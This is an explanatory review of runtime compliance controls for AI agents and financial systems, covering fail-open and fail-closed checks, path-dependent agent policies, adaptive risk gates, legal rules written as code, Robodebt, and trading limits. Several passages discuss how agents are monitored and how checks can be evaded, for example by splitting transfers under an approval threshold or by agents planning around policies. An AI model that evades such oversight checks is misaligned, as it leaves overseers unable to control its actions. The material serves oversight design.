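The result of a check made in advance can go out of date. If the sanctions list changes at noon and the firm finishes rescreening its customers at 2 pm, it will process about 83,000 payments in between, some of them with old flags. The committee should know about this delay, because the firm can break the law during it even when the hard constraint works as its engineers intended.

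Average check times are also a poor guide to whether the time limit is long enough. If checks usually take 5 milliseconds but exceed a 20-millisecond limit in 1 case out of 1,000, a system that handles a million payments a day will have 1,000 that reach the deadline without an answer.

### When a check can't finish

For those payments, the software has to fail closed (block the payment) or fail open (let it through). The right choice depends on the constraint, so one setting for the whole pipeline is likely to be wrong for part of it.

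Suppose the fraud-scoring service is down for ten minutes and almost 7,000 payments arrive in that time. If the firm fails closed, it refuses all of them, and nearly all are from honest customers. If it fails open, it lets through about seven frauds averaging €80 each and loses around €560. Failing open is cheaper as long as the outage is short and the fraudsters don't know about it.

A gang that discovered the outage would send as many payments as it could, and a gang that knew how the firm responds to outages might try to cause one by flooding the service with requests. The firm could reduce this risk by failing open only for payments under €50 at shops where the customer has used the card before, and declining all others until the service recovers.

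The sanctions check should fail closed, blocking the action whenever the check can't run, because the law still applies when the database is down. Kaptein and colleagues consider this the only acceptable default where regulation requires the guarantee. They recommend backup systems and constant health monitoring because one failed policy service could otherwise stop every agent in the organisation. Besanson applies the same rule to human approval. If an overloaded review queue let actions through, they would skip approval just when the most cases needed it.

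Failing closed, which means blocking an action when its check can't be completed, can also harm people, such as a customer whose card doesn't work at a pharmacy. In a moving vehicle, blocking the next command could cause a crash, so failing closed has to mean switching to a safe fallback. The choice between failing open and failing closed is part of the firm's risk appetite. If the committee doesn't make it, an engineer will probably make it by accident when deciding what the code does after a timeout.

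### A simulated purchasing agent

Besanson tested SARC on a simulated agent that placed orders for a company, using 50 random seeds and 1,000 orders per run. He set the agent's reward to the total amount it spent, to push it towards breaking the rules. The hard constraint required approval for orders above €50,000. A soft constraint was meant to slow further buying once spending reached €475,000 in 24 hours. An escalation constraint required a person to review first-time suppliers, who accounted for about 13.5% of orders.

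He compared SARC with four simpler arrangements. The first only audited orders afterwards. The second filtered the agent's text output, and he assumed this filter would catch a quarter of the unapproved large orders. The third used workflow rules that blocked large orders in the orchestrating code but did not enforce the other constraints. The fourth was a policy-as-code system, which evaluates rules written in a machine-readable language. It covered large orders and new suppliers but could not slow spending. The table gives averages per run.

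| Arrangement | Large orders without approval | Orders over the spending limit | New suppliers without review | Cases sent to a person | Assumed delay per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 | 0 | 0 ms |
| Output filter | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 | 0 | 7 ms |
| Workflow rules | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 | 0 | 12 ms |
| Policy as code | 0 | 937.1 | 0 | 133.8 | 15 ms |
| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 | 160.2 | 21 ms |

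SARC and two of the simpler arrangements all had zero violations of the hard constraint. This was the only possible result, because all three checked large orders before placing them, using a predicate that was never wrong. On the soft constraint, SARC had 89.5% fewer overages than policy as code because Besanson gave SARC a response that slows buying and gave policy as code none. He acknowledges this and expects that a policy-as-code system with the same response would achieve a similar reduction.

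The spending limit was also very tight for this agent. Orders in the simulation average about €10,000, so an agent that doesn't slow down reaches €475,000 after about 47 orders, and almost every later order counts as an overage. Slowing the agent must have delayed many purchases. Besanson counts the added latency and the escalations as drawbacks of SARC, but he doesn't report how many legitimate purchases arrived late. He assumes each escalation takes six minutes, so the 160 escalations per 1,000 orders take 16 hours of staff time.

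The more useful experiment tested unreliable checks. When the predicate missed 10% of violations, an average of 2.52 large orders per run went through without approval. When enforcement also failed 5% of the time, for instance because a monitor was down, the average rose to 3.66. Besanson's conclusion that the remaining violations depend on errors in the checks rather than on the number of opportunities is too strong, because a check that misses 10% of violations will miss twice as many if there are twice as many attempts. The experiment didn't vary the number of attempts, and its results are close to the 26.8 opportunities multiplied by the error rate.

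If 20 of the payment firm's daily payments involve people on the sanctions list and the check misses 1% of them, about 18 forbidden payments will go through in a quarter. If the number of attempts doubles, so will the number of breaches, even with no change to the code.

A simulation can't show the real error rate. Besanson's errors occur at random, whereas a faulty name-matching rule may miss every name transliterated from a certain alphabet, and people who want to evade the rule can learn which names get through. His simulation includes no attackers, and its latency figures are assumed inputs. The test shows that the design behaves as described when its parts work, but a risk committee most needs to know whether a company could build parts that work this well.

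### Permission that depends on earlier steps

The checks so far mostly examine one action at a time. Kaptein and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for agents, because two steps that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, an agent may be allowed to read confidential customer records and to send email, but if it emails someone outside the company right after reading the records, it could leak them. Ordinary access control, which gives each program a list of permitted actions, can't distinguish that email from a harmless one.

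In one proposal, a policy takes four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps it has completed, the action it proposes, and information shared between all the organisation's agents. The policy outputs a number from 0 to 1, interpreted as the probability that the action would violate it. Access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

The software can keep a short summary of the agent's history instead of rereading all of it each time. This summary might include the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps so far. When the agent tries to send data outside the organisation, one sample policy calculates a score by dividing the highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed by the maximum level. If the agent has opened a level 3 file on a scale that goes up to 4, an outgoing email scores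 0.75. The software then lets the email go, pauses it for a hint or human approval, or ends the task, depending on the organisation's thresholds.

With several policies, they combine the scores as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ),

which is meant to be the probability of violating at least one. Ten policies that each give 0.05 produce a combined score of about 0.40. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores can add up to block an action that no single policy would block. They recommend running new policies without enforcement at first to see what would have happened. There is a further problem, though. The formula is only correct if the policies are independent, and ten rules that all react to the same confidential file are nowhere near independent.

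The framework would also let an organisation set a budget for the expected number of tasks that violate a policy. This would appeal to a risk committee because it resembles a numerical risk appetite, but the scores can't yet be relied on as probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has enough labelled records to confirm that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation, and they present no experiments. The software they describe, from a company called Kyvvu with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated, uses the scores as measures of severity. A committee could still use yes-or-no rules about earlier steps, which Kaptein and colleagues expect to make up most policies.

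Some organisations can't enforce even these in advance. A company that uses another firm's agents may only receive a log of what they did, so it can detect policy violations but can't prevent them. Information shared between agents can also arrive too late. If one agent opens confidential deal documents while another is trading, the check on the trade may run before the shared record updates. The framework also assumes that agents don't plan around the policies, which Kaptein and colleagues call a fragile assumption.

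### Limits that adapt

Path-dependent rules only cover sequences that somebody thought of beforehand. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, try to account for the rest by estimating the risk that individual checks miss. Their principle is to allow an action only if

S ≥ B + margin,

where S is the agent's observed capacity to act correctly and B is an estimated upper bound on unobserved risk. B has three parts, covering drift in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups, and the difference between how an action looks alone and what it means in a sequence.

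Their software, RiskGate, calculates an index from −1 to 1 instead of this subtraction. The index is a weighted average of safety margins for drift, bias and stability. RiskGate uses separate rules to look for suspicious sequences.

In the main RiskGate example, an attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below the $5,000 at which a second person has to approve. The index hardly moves from its starting value of 0.913, and the measure of drift stays far below its threshold. RiskGate catches the attack with a sequence rule that looks for at least three transfers to one destination that are each below $5,000 but together reach it. The system also requires a risk score to pass a cut-off, and it blocks only the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has gone. The adaptive part contributes nothing here, and a policy of the kind Kaptein and colleagues describe could have applied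 the same rule.

RiskGate's automatic controller can tighten its thresholds or stop the agent, but only a person can loosen them, much as the example firm's duty manager can only tighten the fraud cut-off. This protects against an attacker who gradually trains the system to accept worse behaviour. Marín and Chaudhary prove that the controller always has a permitted move, but this is a modest result because stopping is always permitted. A run of false alarms could also leave the thresholds so tight that the agent is useless until someone intervenes.

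RiskGate is meant to overestimate risk rather than underestimate it. The paper cites the scoring for the component that learns the drift thresholds as an example, but that scoring gives −2 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed anomaly, so it favors missing anomalies over raising false alarms. RiskGate hasn't been tested on real or simulated traffic, so it isn't clear how much this would matter.

RiskGate also predicts when the index will reach zero by extending its recent trend in a straight line. In a second worked example, an agent handling loan applications gradually starts refusing a minority group more often. After 300 applications, the index is 0.760 and falling by 0.000624 per application, so RiskGate predicts it will reach zero after about 1,219 more. But the gap in refusal rates is already 15.6 percentage points and growing by 0.052 points per application, so it will pass the 25-point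 limit after about 181 more. Marín and Chaudhary call the forecast conservative, but relying on an upper bound for the time remaining could lead someone to act too late. They acknowledge that good readings for drift and stability keep the average high, and they rely on monitoring each constraint separately to catch the problem sooner. A lender would do better to set its alarm on the refusal gap itself.

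## Turning legal rules into checks a machine can run

If a gate's predicate misstates the law, the firm can break the law even when the gate stops every payment the predicate catches. Turning a rule written for lawyers into code means settling what the rule means and whether the firm has the data to apply it, which is often harder than the programming.

### From a statute to a predicate

Suppose a law requires payment firms, from 1 January 2027, to verify the payer's identity before making a payment of more than €1,000 to a new recipient. Even a rule this specific would raise questions for the engineer programming it. Is a recipient new if the customer once ordered a payment to them and then cancelled it? Does the law cover a payment ordered on 31 December that the firm makes on 2 January? If nobody answers these questions, the engineer will guess, and the firm will apply that guess as its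 interpretation of the law.

The firm should therefore write down its interpretation, with reasons, next to the source text before anyone writes code. The example firm interprets a recipient as new until the customer has completed a payment to them, and the law as covering every payment the firm makes from 1 January, regardless of when the customer ordered it. The firm's chief lawyer signs the interpretation, because they can commit the firm to a legal position and gain nothing from approving more payments. The engineer signs a statement that the code does what the interpretation requires. The chief lawyer can still be wrong. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) points out that only the courts can give an authentic interpretation, and only of provisions that come up in a case.

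The predicate then takes a few lines:

```
RULE    first-payment check, version 1
SOURCE  imaginary Payments Act, section 12
APPLIES to payments made on or after 1 January 2027

IF   the amount is more than 1,000 euros
AND  the customer has completed no earlier payment to this recipient
AND  the customer has not passed an identity check for this payment
THEN block the payment
ELSE go on to the next check
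```

The firm has to confirm that it holds the data each line needs. If it deletes payment records after five years, a recipient the customer paid six years ago will look new. That mistake only leads to an extra identity check for the customer, but the lawyer should know about it.

The lawyer should also write test cases, with the right answers, before seeing the code. For example, a payment of exactly €1,000 to a new recipient should go on to the next check, but one of €1,000.01 without an identity check should not. In a third test, a customer might pay a new recipient €1 and then €5,000 a minute later. Under the signed interpretation, the second payment needs no identity check because the recipient is no longer new. A thief could avoid the check this way every time, so the lawyer would probably reconsider the interpretation after writing this test.

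Finally, the firm has to give the rule a version number and an effective date, and keep old versions because a dispute about a December payment may arise in March. Effective dates can be hard to get right. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, wrote a program to decide whether a listed Korean company counted as a small or medium enterprise in a given year, and compared its answers with company disclosures in 10,901 cases. New size limits took effect in 2015, but a transitional provision in an addendum at the end of the decree let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Adding this provision to the program raised agreement for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86% to 89–90%.

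A program that always loads the latest document can also apply rules before they take effect. The US government issues each year's income-tax amounts the previous autumn, so in December the newest document contains next year's amounts.

### Rules as code

Every firm under the imaginary law would have to do this work, and each might interpret the law differently. Some governments have tried to do it once for everyone by publishing existing laws, or drafting new ones, in a form that computers can run. This is usually called rules as code, though COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, found no settled agreement on what the term covers. The idea goes back at least to 1986, when researchers wrote the British Nationality Act as a program. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) list New Zealand, Denmark, France and New South Wales among the places that have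 used rules as code. They concede that only prescriptive rules translate readily, even though they are promoting a legal architecture of their own.

OpenFisca is an open-source platform for tax and benefit rules. Programmers write the formulas in Python and store amounts, such as an income ceiling, separately with the dates they took effect, so the same program can calculate a family's benefit under this year's law or an earlier year's.

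Catala, a programming language designed for legislation, keeps the law and the code in one document. Each article of the statute stands next to the lines that implement it, so a lawyer and a programmer can check them together. A programmer can also write a general rule first and its exceptions afterwards, as legislators tend to do. *Catala* (2021) describes a program for the whole of French family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The program is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law.

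The Catala team found that its results differed from OpenFisca's and traced the difference to the OpenFisca code, which, according to Bae, had left out a rule. A firm could use this method for its most important legal checks by having two people code the same provision separately and investigating every case where the programs give different results. This won't catch a mistake that both people make.

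### Policy engines and what a proof covers

The payment firm mostly needs quick answers about what is permitted, which a policy engine can provide. The payment software sends the engine a request with the relevant data, and the engine applies its rules and returns a decision. Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source engine, has its own rule language, Rego. Cedar is a newer language and engine from Amazon Web Services. Both keep the rules outside the application's code, so the firm can change a legal rule in one place without rewriting the payment software.

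*Cedar* (2024) reports that the Cedar language performs far better than Rego. Amazon's own engineers made the comparison, so an independent one would be more convincing. More unusually, Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a property holds for every possible input, not just the ones tested.

For the first-payment rule, the property might be that no payment of more than €1,000 to a new recipient goes ahead without a passed identity check. The rule has this property on its own, but the system could lose it if the marketing team adds a rule that immediately approves payments for customers of ten years' standing, and the software applies that rule first. A solver, a program that searches for inputs that break a stated property, would find a counterexample, such as a ten-year customer sending €5,000 to a new recipient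 with no check. Ordinary tests would find it only if somebody thought of that combination. Developers can use the same kind of analysis to confirm that a tidied-up set of Cedar policies permits exactly the same requests as the old set.

The engine could also be faulty. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar's developers wrote a simple model of the engine in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved properties of the model. They then ran the model and the production code on many random inputs and compared the results. They found four bugs by modelling the part that checks policies for mistakes and proving properties of it. The proofs apply only to the model, so the evidence that the production code behaves the same way comes from testing.

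A proof also can't show that the firm proved the right property. The version of the rule that a thief can evade by first sending €1 still passes verification, because the recipient no longer counts as new after that payment. The solver's result depends on the lawyer's definition and the payment history both being correct, and the solver checks neither.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a program can do when it calculates correctly but misapplies the law. The government began the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare benefits. It used income averaging, which spread a person's annual earnings, taken from tax data, evenly across the fortnights of the year.

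In an example with illustrative figures, someone earns $13,000 over 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. The person can earn $300 a fortnight without losing any benefit (the free area) and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that (the taper).

| | 13 fortnights in work, no benefit | 13 fortnights on benefit, no work |
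|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | none to reduce | $0 |
| Reduction after averaging | none to reduce | $100 |

Averaging divides $13,000 by 26 and assigns $500 to every fortnight. That is $200 above the free area, so the program calculates that the person should have received $100 less in each fortnight on benefit. Over 13 fortnights this adds up to a supposed debt of $1,300, although the person reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

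Averaging can also miss real overpayments. If someone on benefit all year earns $600 every second fortnight and nothing in between, their benefit should be cut by $150 in each working fortnight, or $1,950 in total. Their average earnings are $300 a fortnight, exactly the free area, so the program would calculate no reduction. The method is reliable only for people whose earnings stay much the same all year, and many benefit recipients' earnings vary. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, singles out students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide (*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, The Conversation).

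Legally, officials had to establish that a person was overpaid in a particular fortnight, and LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* explains that they couldn't do that from an annual figure. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the scheme used it, didn't produce accurate results or comply with the income provisions of the Social Security Act. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

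Before Robodebt, officials used averaging in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that it gave the right figure, according to extracts from the Commission's report published by Self-Employed Australia. Robodebt applied averaging automatically whenever someone failed to supply other information that the department accepted, and it took compliance officers out of most cases. In effect, the government required recipients to disprove debts without first establishing that they owed them.

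The steps above would have caught this early. Listing the required data should have stopped the project, because the Act called for fortnightly income and the tax data were annual. A single test case with a half-year job would have revealed the false debt. The signature is the more troubling step, because the inquiry heard evidence that officials ignored questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal (The New Daily, 2023). A lawyer's signature therefore protects people only if the software can't go live without it.

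The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. By then, The New Daily reports, the government had wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that a later settlement brought repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion, and that the inquiry found the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

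The Commission recommended that agencies explain in plain language on their websites when and how they automate decisions. In October 2025, Australia's information commissioner checked 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only 17% disclosed in their published information that they did so, according to Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting*.

### Language models as translators

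Language models can now draft the code for these checks, which removes some of the manual work, though coding the rules by hand may take less time than people expect. For *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), one researcher translated 332 legal provisions into Python by hand in two weeks, at about five minutes a paragraph.

*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) presents a pipeline that turns policy documents into structured rules. The pipeline splits a document into paragraphs and picks out those likely to contain an obligation or a ban. A language model then fills in a fixed form for each rule, recording who must comply, the conditions, the exceptions, the requirement and the evidence that would show compliance. A second model looks for faults, such as a missing scope, and a third makes small repairs. Other steps merge duplicates and can use a solver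 to find rules that contradict each other. A model also labels each rule as testable or not, and it marked 86% of the rules from HIPAA, the US health privacy law, as testable, but only a third of those from the EU's AI Act.

To judge accuracy, two people independently extracted rules from the same passages, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The pipeline produced at least one rule for 55% of the relevant passages in the AI Act and 76% in HIPAA, with the other two documents in between. The contents of its rules matched the human versions much less well, with an average similarity between fields of 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures are approximate because another language model scored most of the fields. Datla and colleagues describe the rules as closely matching human work, which is fair for finding the right passages but hard to reconcile with the field scores.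 The common errors they list include dropped qualifiers and confusion between "may", "should" and "shall", which can reverse what a firm has to do.

They also tested whether such rules change behaviour. They gave an AI assistant three rules from HIPAA: to use health information only as the law permits, never to use genetic information for insurance underwriting, and to disclose payments for marketing. They then compared the assistant's responses with and without the rules on 60 prompts, 20 of each kind below.

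| Prompts | Violations without the rules | Violations with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 2% | 0% |
| Disguised requests | 58% | 8% |
| Requests built from several parts | 42% | 6% |
| All | 34% | 5% |

The fall from 34% to 5% is large, and most of it comes from prompts designed to cause trouble. But a language model judged violations by comparing each answer with a written version of the rule. If the pipeline's version of a HIPAA rule was wrong, an assistant that followed it would still have scored well. Datla and colleagues don't report how often the rules made the assistant refuse a legitimate request, so the drawbacks of the improvement are unknown.

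Two newer studies use reference answers from outside the experiment. In one of them, *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) had GPT-5.1 translate Dutch planning law and compared the results with the decision models behind the government's permit website. Even when the prompt listed the required inputs and outputs, the generated models gave the official answer in only 51–53% of test scenarios on average. For one rule on wind turbine noise, the generated model had almost the same structure as the official one but agreed with it 30% of the time, so a reviewer comparing diagrams could easily have approved it. Counting only the best of five attempts, GPT-5.1 reached at least 90% agreement for half of the models. That's encouraging, but someone without the official answers wouldn't know which attempt to keep.

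Graus's figures probably understate what current systems can do. He switched off the model's reasoning, his tests gave rare combinations of inputs the same weight as common ones, and newer models have come out since.

Bae tested newer models on the Korean company rules and found a different problem. Given the right provisions, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote programs that agreed with Bae's reading of the law in 98.9% of cases, but with the companies' disclosures in only 89.0%. Given no legal text, it still scored 93.9% and 86.6%. High scores are easy to get here because only about 12% of cases fall within 20% of a size limit. But leaving out a provision can still cause many errors for the companies it covers. For companies protected by the transitional provision, Claude Opus 5.5's programs matched the 2015 disclosures 93.5% of the time when the model was given a fuller set of provisions, but only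 34.8% when it was given a standard list that omitted the addenda.

The disclosures are the companies' own judgements, so some mismatches may be their mistakes. Even so, a firm that grades a translation only against its own lawyer's answers learns only whether the model's translation matches those answers. The firm should also test the translation on cases that someone else decided, such as a regulator's published decisions.

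*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a division of labour in which "LLMs translate, formal systems verify, humans adjudicate". *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) applies a practical version of this to the GDPR article that lists the lawful grounds for using personal data. A language model produces plain if-then rules alongside the code, and legal experts check and correct them, so they can read what they approve. Their check remains the hardest part, because a solver can find a contradiction but can't detect that the model dropped the word "solely" when translating the law.

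### Clear tests and open standards

The first-payment law suits code because it depends on an amount, a date and a payment history. *Closing the Loop* (2026) also lists deadlines, tax calculations, eligibility rules and cross-references. A rule that the firm must refuse a payment when it has "reasonable grounds" to suspect money laundering would be harder to code. A transfer to an account the police have named is an easy case, but a student who receives five transfers from strangers in one week may be moving stolen money or selling furniture before going home for the summer.

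The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the open texture of law. *Metis AI* (2026) quotes his distinction between a legal concept's "core of settled meaning" and the "penumbra of doubt" around it. Code works well in the core, but any threshold in the penumbra is the firm's own invention and may be a poor substitute for the judgement the law calls for.

Bae gives an example from German hospitals, which must reach a minimum number of certain procedures to be entitled to perform them. A program can easily check the number, but if it checked nothing else, it would refuse every hospital site below the minimum. Insurers deciding on entitlement also apply a test of "justified substantial doubts", and over four years the share of sites below the minimum that were nonetheless entitled rose from 34% to 64%.

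Before encoding a law, it helps to know how open-textured its terms are. In *The challenge of open-texture in law*, Guitton, Tamo-Larrieux and colleagues propose measuring this to help judge whether encoding a document is feasible. The payment firm could estimate it roughly by having a lawyer mark every phrase that two sensible colleagues might apply differently.

The firm can still automate part of the work on a standard. It can use a predicate such as "five or more transfers from strangers in a week" to pick out payments for a person to judge, provided nobody mistakes the predicate for the legal test. *Closing the Loop* also suggests that software could check the form of a judgement, for example whether a court balancing several rights has discussed all of them. The firm's software could likewise keep a laundering case open until the reviewer has recorded where the money came from and what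 the customer said about it. Some duties can't be checked one payment at a time, including the duty of human oversight and duties under discrimination law, which can depend on how a system treats whole groups.

Australia has been moving further towards automated judgement. In July 2026, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that a disability-insurance bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that people would find automated decisions harder to challenge. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that the bill passed in August. A law like this can give an automated judgement legal authority, one of the things Robodebt lacked, but it doesn't make the judgement easier to program.

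### Objections to fixing one reading

Some legal scholars object to encoding even the clear rules. Hildebrandt warns of "freezing the future and scaling the past" in the subtitle of *Code-driven Law*. When an unforeseen case arises, people can argue about what a written law means and a court can adapt it, but a programmer has to choose a meaning beforehand. The software then applies that meaning to everyone, including people whose circumstances the programmer didn't foresee. In a recent example, iTnews reports that Australia's aged-care assessment tool gave some people whose health had worsened a lower level of support, and that human assessors couldn't override it.

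Which meaning to encode is also less obvious than programmers tend to think. In an experiment described in *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs*, three experienced coders independently encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. Barnes argues that a rules-as-code project is credible only if it accounts for how courts interpret statutes, which also affects what legal status the code can have.

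Coders diverge less when they first agree on key terms, and Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024) found that combining manual and automated checks made their rules significantly more similar, although difficulties of interpretation remained. Coders can still agree on the same mistake. *Closing the Loop* addresses a deeper objection, associated with the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that judges find the law through moral and political interpretation instead of reading it off from rules. It argues that people can do this interpreting while they design the code. That works for arguments somebody has already had, but Hildebrandt is mostly worried about new ones.

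A more practical reply is that large organisations already settle on one reading of a rule. A benefits office gives its staff a manual, and a mistake in the manual can go unnoticed for years. Code at least makes the reading explicit, and if a court rejects that reading, the office can recalculate stored payments to find everyone affected. This helps only if people can challenge a decision and somebody has the power to overrule the software.

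The firm can also avoid committing fully to one reading of a rule when its meaning is in doubt. Bae found a sentence in the Korean transitional provision that allows two readings, and found no court or ministry that had chosen between them. The readings gave different answers in 189 cases, and the disclosures were more consistent with one of them in 130. Bae kept that reading but reported results under both. The payment firm could apply both readings of a disputed rule to every payment and send a person only the payments where the answers differ. If there were 40 of these a day and each took 4 minutes, one reviewer could check them in less than three hours.

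## Financial limits applied to each order or payment

A financial limit is easier to put into code than most laws, because software can compare an amount with a threshold without interpreting anything. It is harder to choose the threshold, decide what counts towards it, and prevent people who want it higher from changing it. Stock market regulators have written detailed rules on all three, because a faulty trading program can send thousands of orders before anyone notices.

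### What a US broker must check

Investors who don't belong to a stock exchange have to trade through a member, usually a broker. The broker is legally responsible for every order that carries its identifier. Some US brokers used to lend that identifier to fast-trading customers and let their orders go straight to the exchange without any checks. This "unfiltered" or "naked" access reduced the customer's latency, but the broker might not know what the customer was trading. Some brokers accepted the customer's assurance that it had its own controls.

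The SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, gave the example of a malfunctioning program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC ended unfiltered access with Rule 15c3-5, which brokers had to follow from July 2011.

Under the rule, a broker's software must reject an order before it reaches the market if the order would take the customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they seem to duplicate earlier ones. Other checks block orders that would break the law, such as orders placed during a trading halt or for securities the customer may not trade. The broker must restrict its trading systems to authorised people, and its surveillance staff must receive an immediate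 report of each completed trade. The chief executive must certify the controls every year.

The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) confirms that the rule covers orders typed by hand as well as those from a program. A broker who takes an order by phone, writes it on paper and trades it in person on the exchange floor can use manual checks. If any electronic system is involved in the trade, the checks must be automatic.

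Brokers also have to count each order towards the customer's credit limit when it enters the market, even though many orders never lead to a trade. Some firms asked the SEC to count only completed trades, but it refused because a customer can build up a large exposure within seconds. It allowed brokers to discount waiting orders according to how likely they are to trade. For example, a customer with a $1 million limit might have $900,000 of orders waiting and send another for $200,000. If the broker counts the waiting orders in full, it must reject the new one. If its model predicts that only a third of them will trade, they count as $300,000 and the new order goes through. The limit then depends on a model that could be badly wrong in a crash, when many more of the waiting orders might trade at once. The SEC expects brokers to keep checking the accuracy of these models.

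### Direct and exclusive control

The rule puts these checks under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so the broker's own staff must be able to watch them in real time, and nobody else may adjust them. A broker can still buy the software from another company or use an exchange's tools, provided the supplier is independent of the customer. But a customer who wants a higher credit limit during the day has to ask the broker. In the SEC's view, a customer that ran the controls would be "policing itself". SEC staff apply the same reasoning to a sister company of the broker, which may not control the limits on its own trading.

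As an exception, a broker can assign some of the legal checks by written contract to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the final investor better, for instance when a check depends on that investor's finances. The first broker remains responsible for the result, and it can't assign the financial limits to anyone.

*Market Access Rule*, a list of findings from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, mentions firms that still let an exchange set their financial thresholds without having any say themselves. The example payment firm could make a similar mistake if it let a large online shop raise its own daily refund limit through the software that connects the two companies. A thief who broke into the shop's systems could then raise the limit before sending the refunds.

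### Five controls on one order

The EU's equivalent is Article 15 of RTS 6, a technical standard that the European Commission (2016) adopted under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading. It requires firms that trade by algorithm to apply five controls to their orders. The UK has an identically worded article in a chapter called *Resilience of Trading Systems*.

Suppose a trading firm's algorithm generates an order to buy 4,000 shares at €25.10 each, when the last trade was at €25. The order and the limits in this table are invented.

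| Control | The firm's limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | 3% either side of the last price, or €24.25 to €25.75 | €25.10 | Pass |
| Maximum order value | €150,000 | €100,400 | Pass |
| Maximum order volume | 5,000 shares | 4,000 shares | Pass |
| Message limit | 200 messages a second | 141st message this second | Pass |
| Execution throttle | 40 runs of the strategy | 41st run | Stop |

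The price collar catches mistakes that the size limits would miss. The SEC gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, and the mistaken one is for fewer shares, so only a check on price would catch it.

In this example, the value limit matters only if the share price rises. At today's price, 5,000 shares at the top of the collar would cost only €128,750, but at €40 a share they would cost about €200,000 and the value limit would block the order. ESMA lets a firm leave out a control if the others already achieve its purpose, as long as the firm explains this in its annual self-assessment. A firm that left out the value limit because of today's share price would have no control to block the €200,000 order after the rise.

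The message limit covers new orders, changes and cancellations. It mainly protects the exchange, since a program stuck in a loop could submit and cancel the same small order thousands of times without buying anything.

The execution throttle, which counts how often the strategy has run, finally blocks the order. Nothing is wrong with the order itself, but 40 purchases in a row may mean that the algorithm hasn't recorded that it already owns the shares. Under Article 15, the trading system must then stay off until a designated staff member turns it back on. A payment firm could use the same control on its daily payments to shops, to stop the batch from running again until someone has confirmed that the first run failed.

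### Who can override a block

The ESMA briefing on algorithmic trading followed a 2024 supervisory exercise on how firms apply these controls. ESMA and the national regulators started the exercise because of a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. They found that most firms had the controls but ran them in different ways, and not always robustly.

Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones as well. A hard block stops the order. ESMA doesn't accept a block as hard if the trader or the trading desk can override it, even if it stops the order for a while, or if the trader can get round it by splitting the order into smaller ones. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader that a limit is near. The trader can dismiss the warning, but ESMA recommends making this take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. Several soft blocks in a row should also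 alert the staff who monitor trading.

Trading, risk and compliance staff set the hard limits together. A firm may leave the soft limits to the trading desk or even to individual traders, if it trains them to choose sensible values. This seems reasonable, because the hard limit still blocks orders that go too far, even if a trader ignores the warning, but it only works if the hard limit isn't set too far beyond the soft one.

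Under RTS 6, a firm can release an order stopped by a hard block in exceptional circumstances, if the risk function verifies it and a designated person authorises it. Because the firm can override the block, even though the trader can't, it is weaker than a hard constraint such as the ban on paying people on a sanctions list.

### Orders in pieces

Large orders can move the price, so trading software often splits a parent order into many child orders and sends them one at a time. If the firm checks only the child orders, it can miss an error in the parent order. Suppose a trader means to buy shares worth €500,000 but types €5 million, and the algorithm splits the order into 100 child orders of €50,000. Each is below the €150,000 limit in the table, so the firm buys ten times the intended amount without triggering the limit.

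ESMA therefore expects firms to apply the value and volume limits to the parent order as well as to each child order. Firms must also add up the child orders as the algorithm sends them and compare the total with the parent order. This comparison catches errors that the first two checks would miss, such as an algorithm sending 130 child orders when a correct parent order required only 100.

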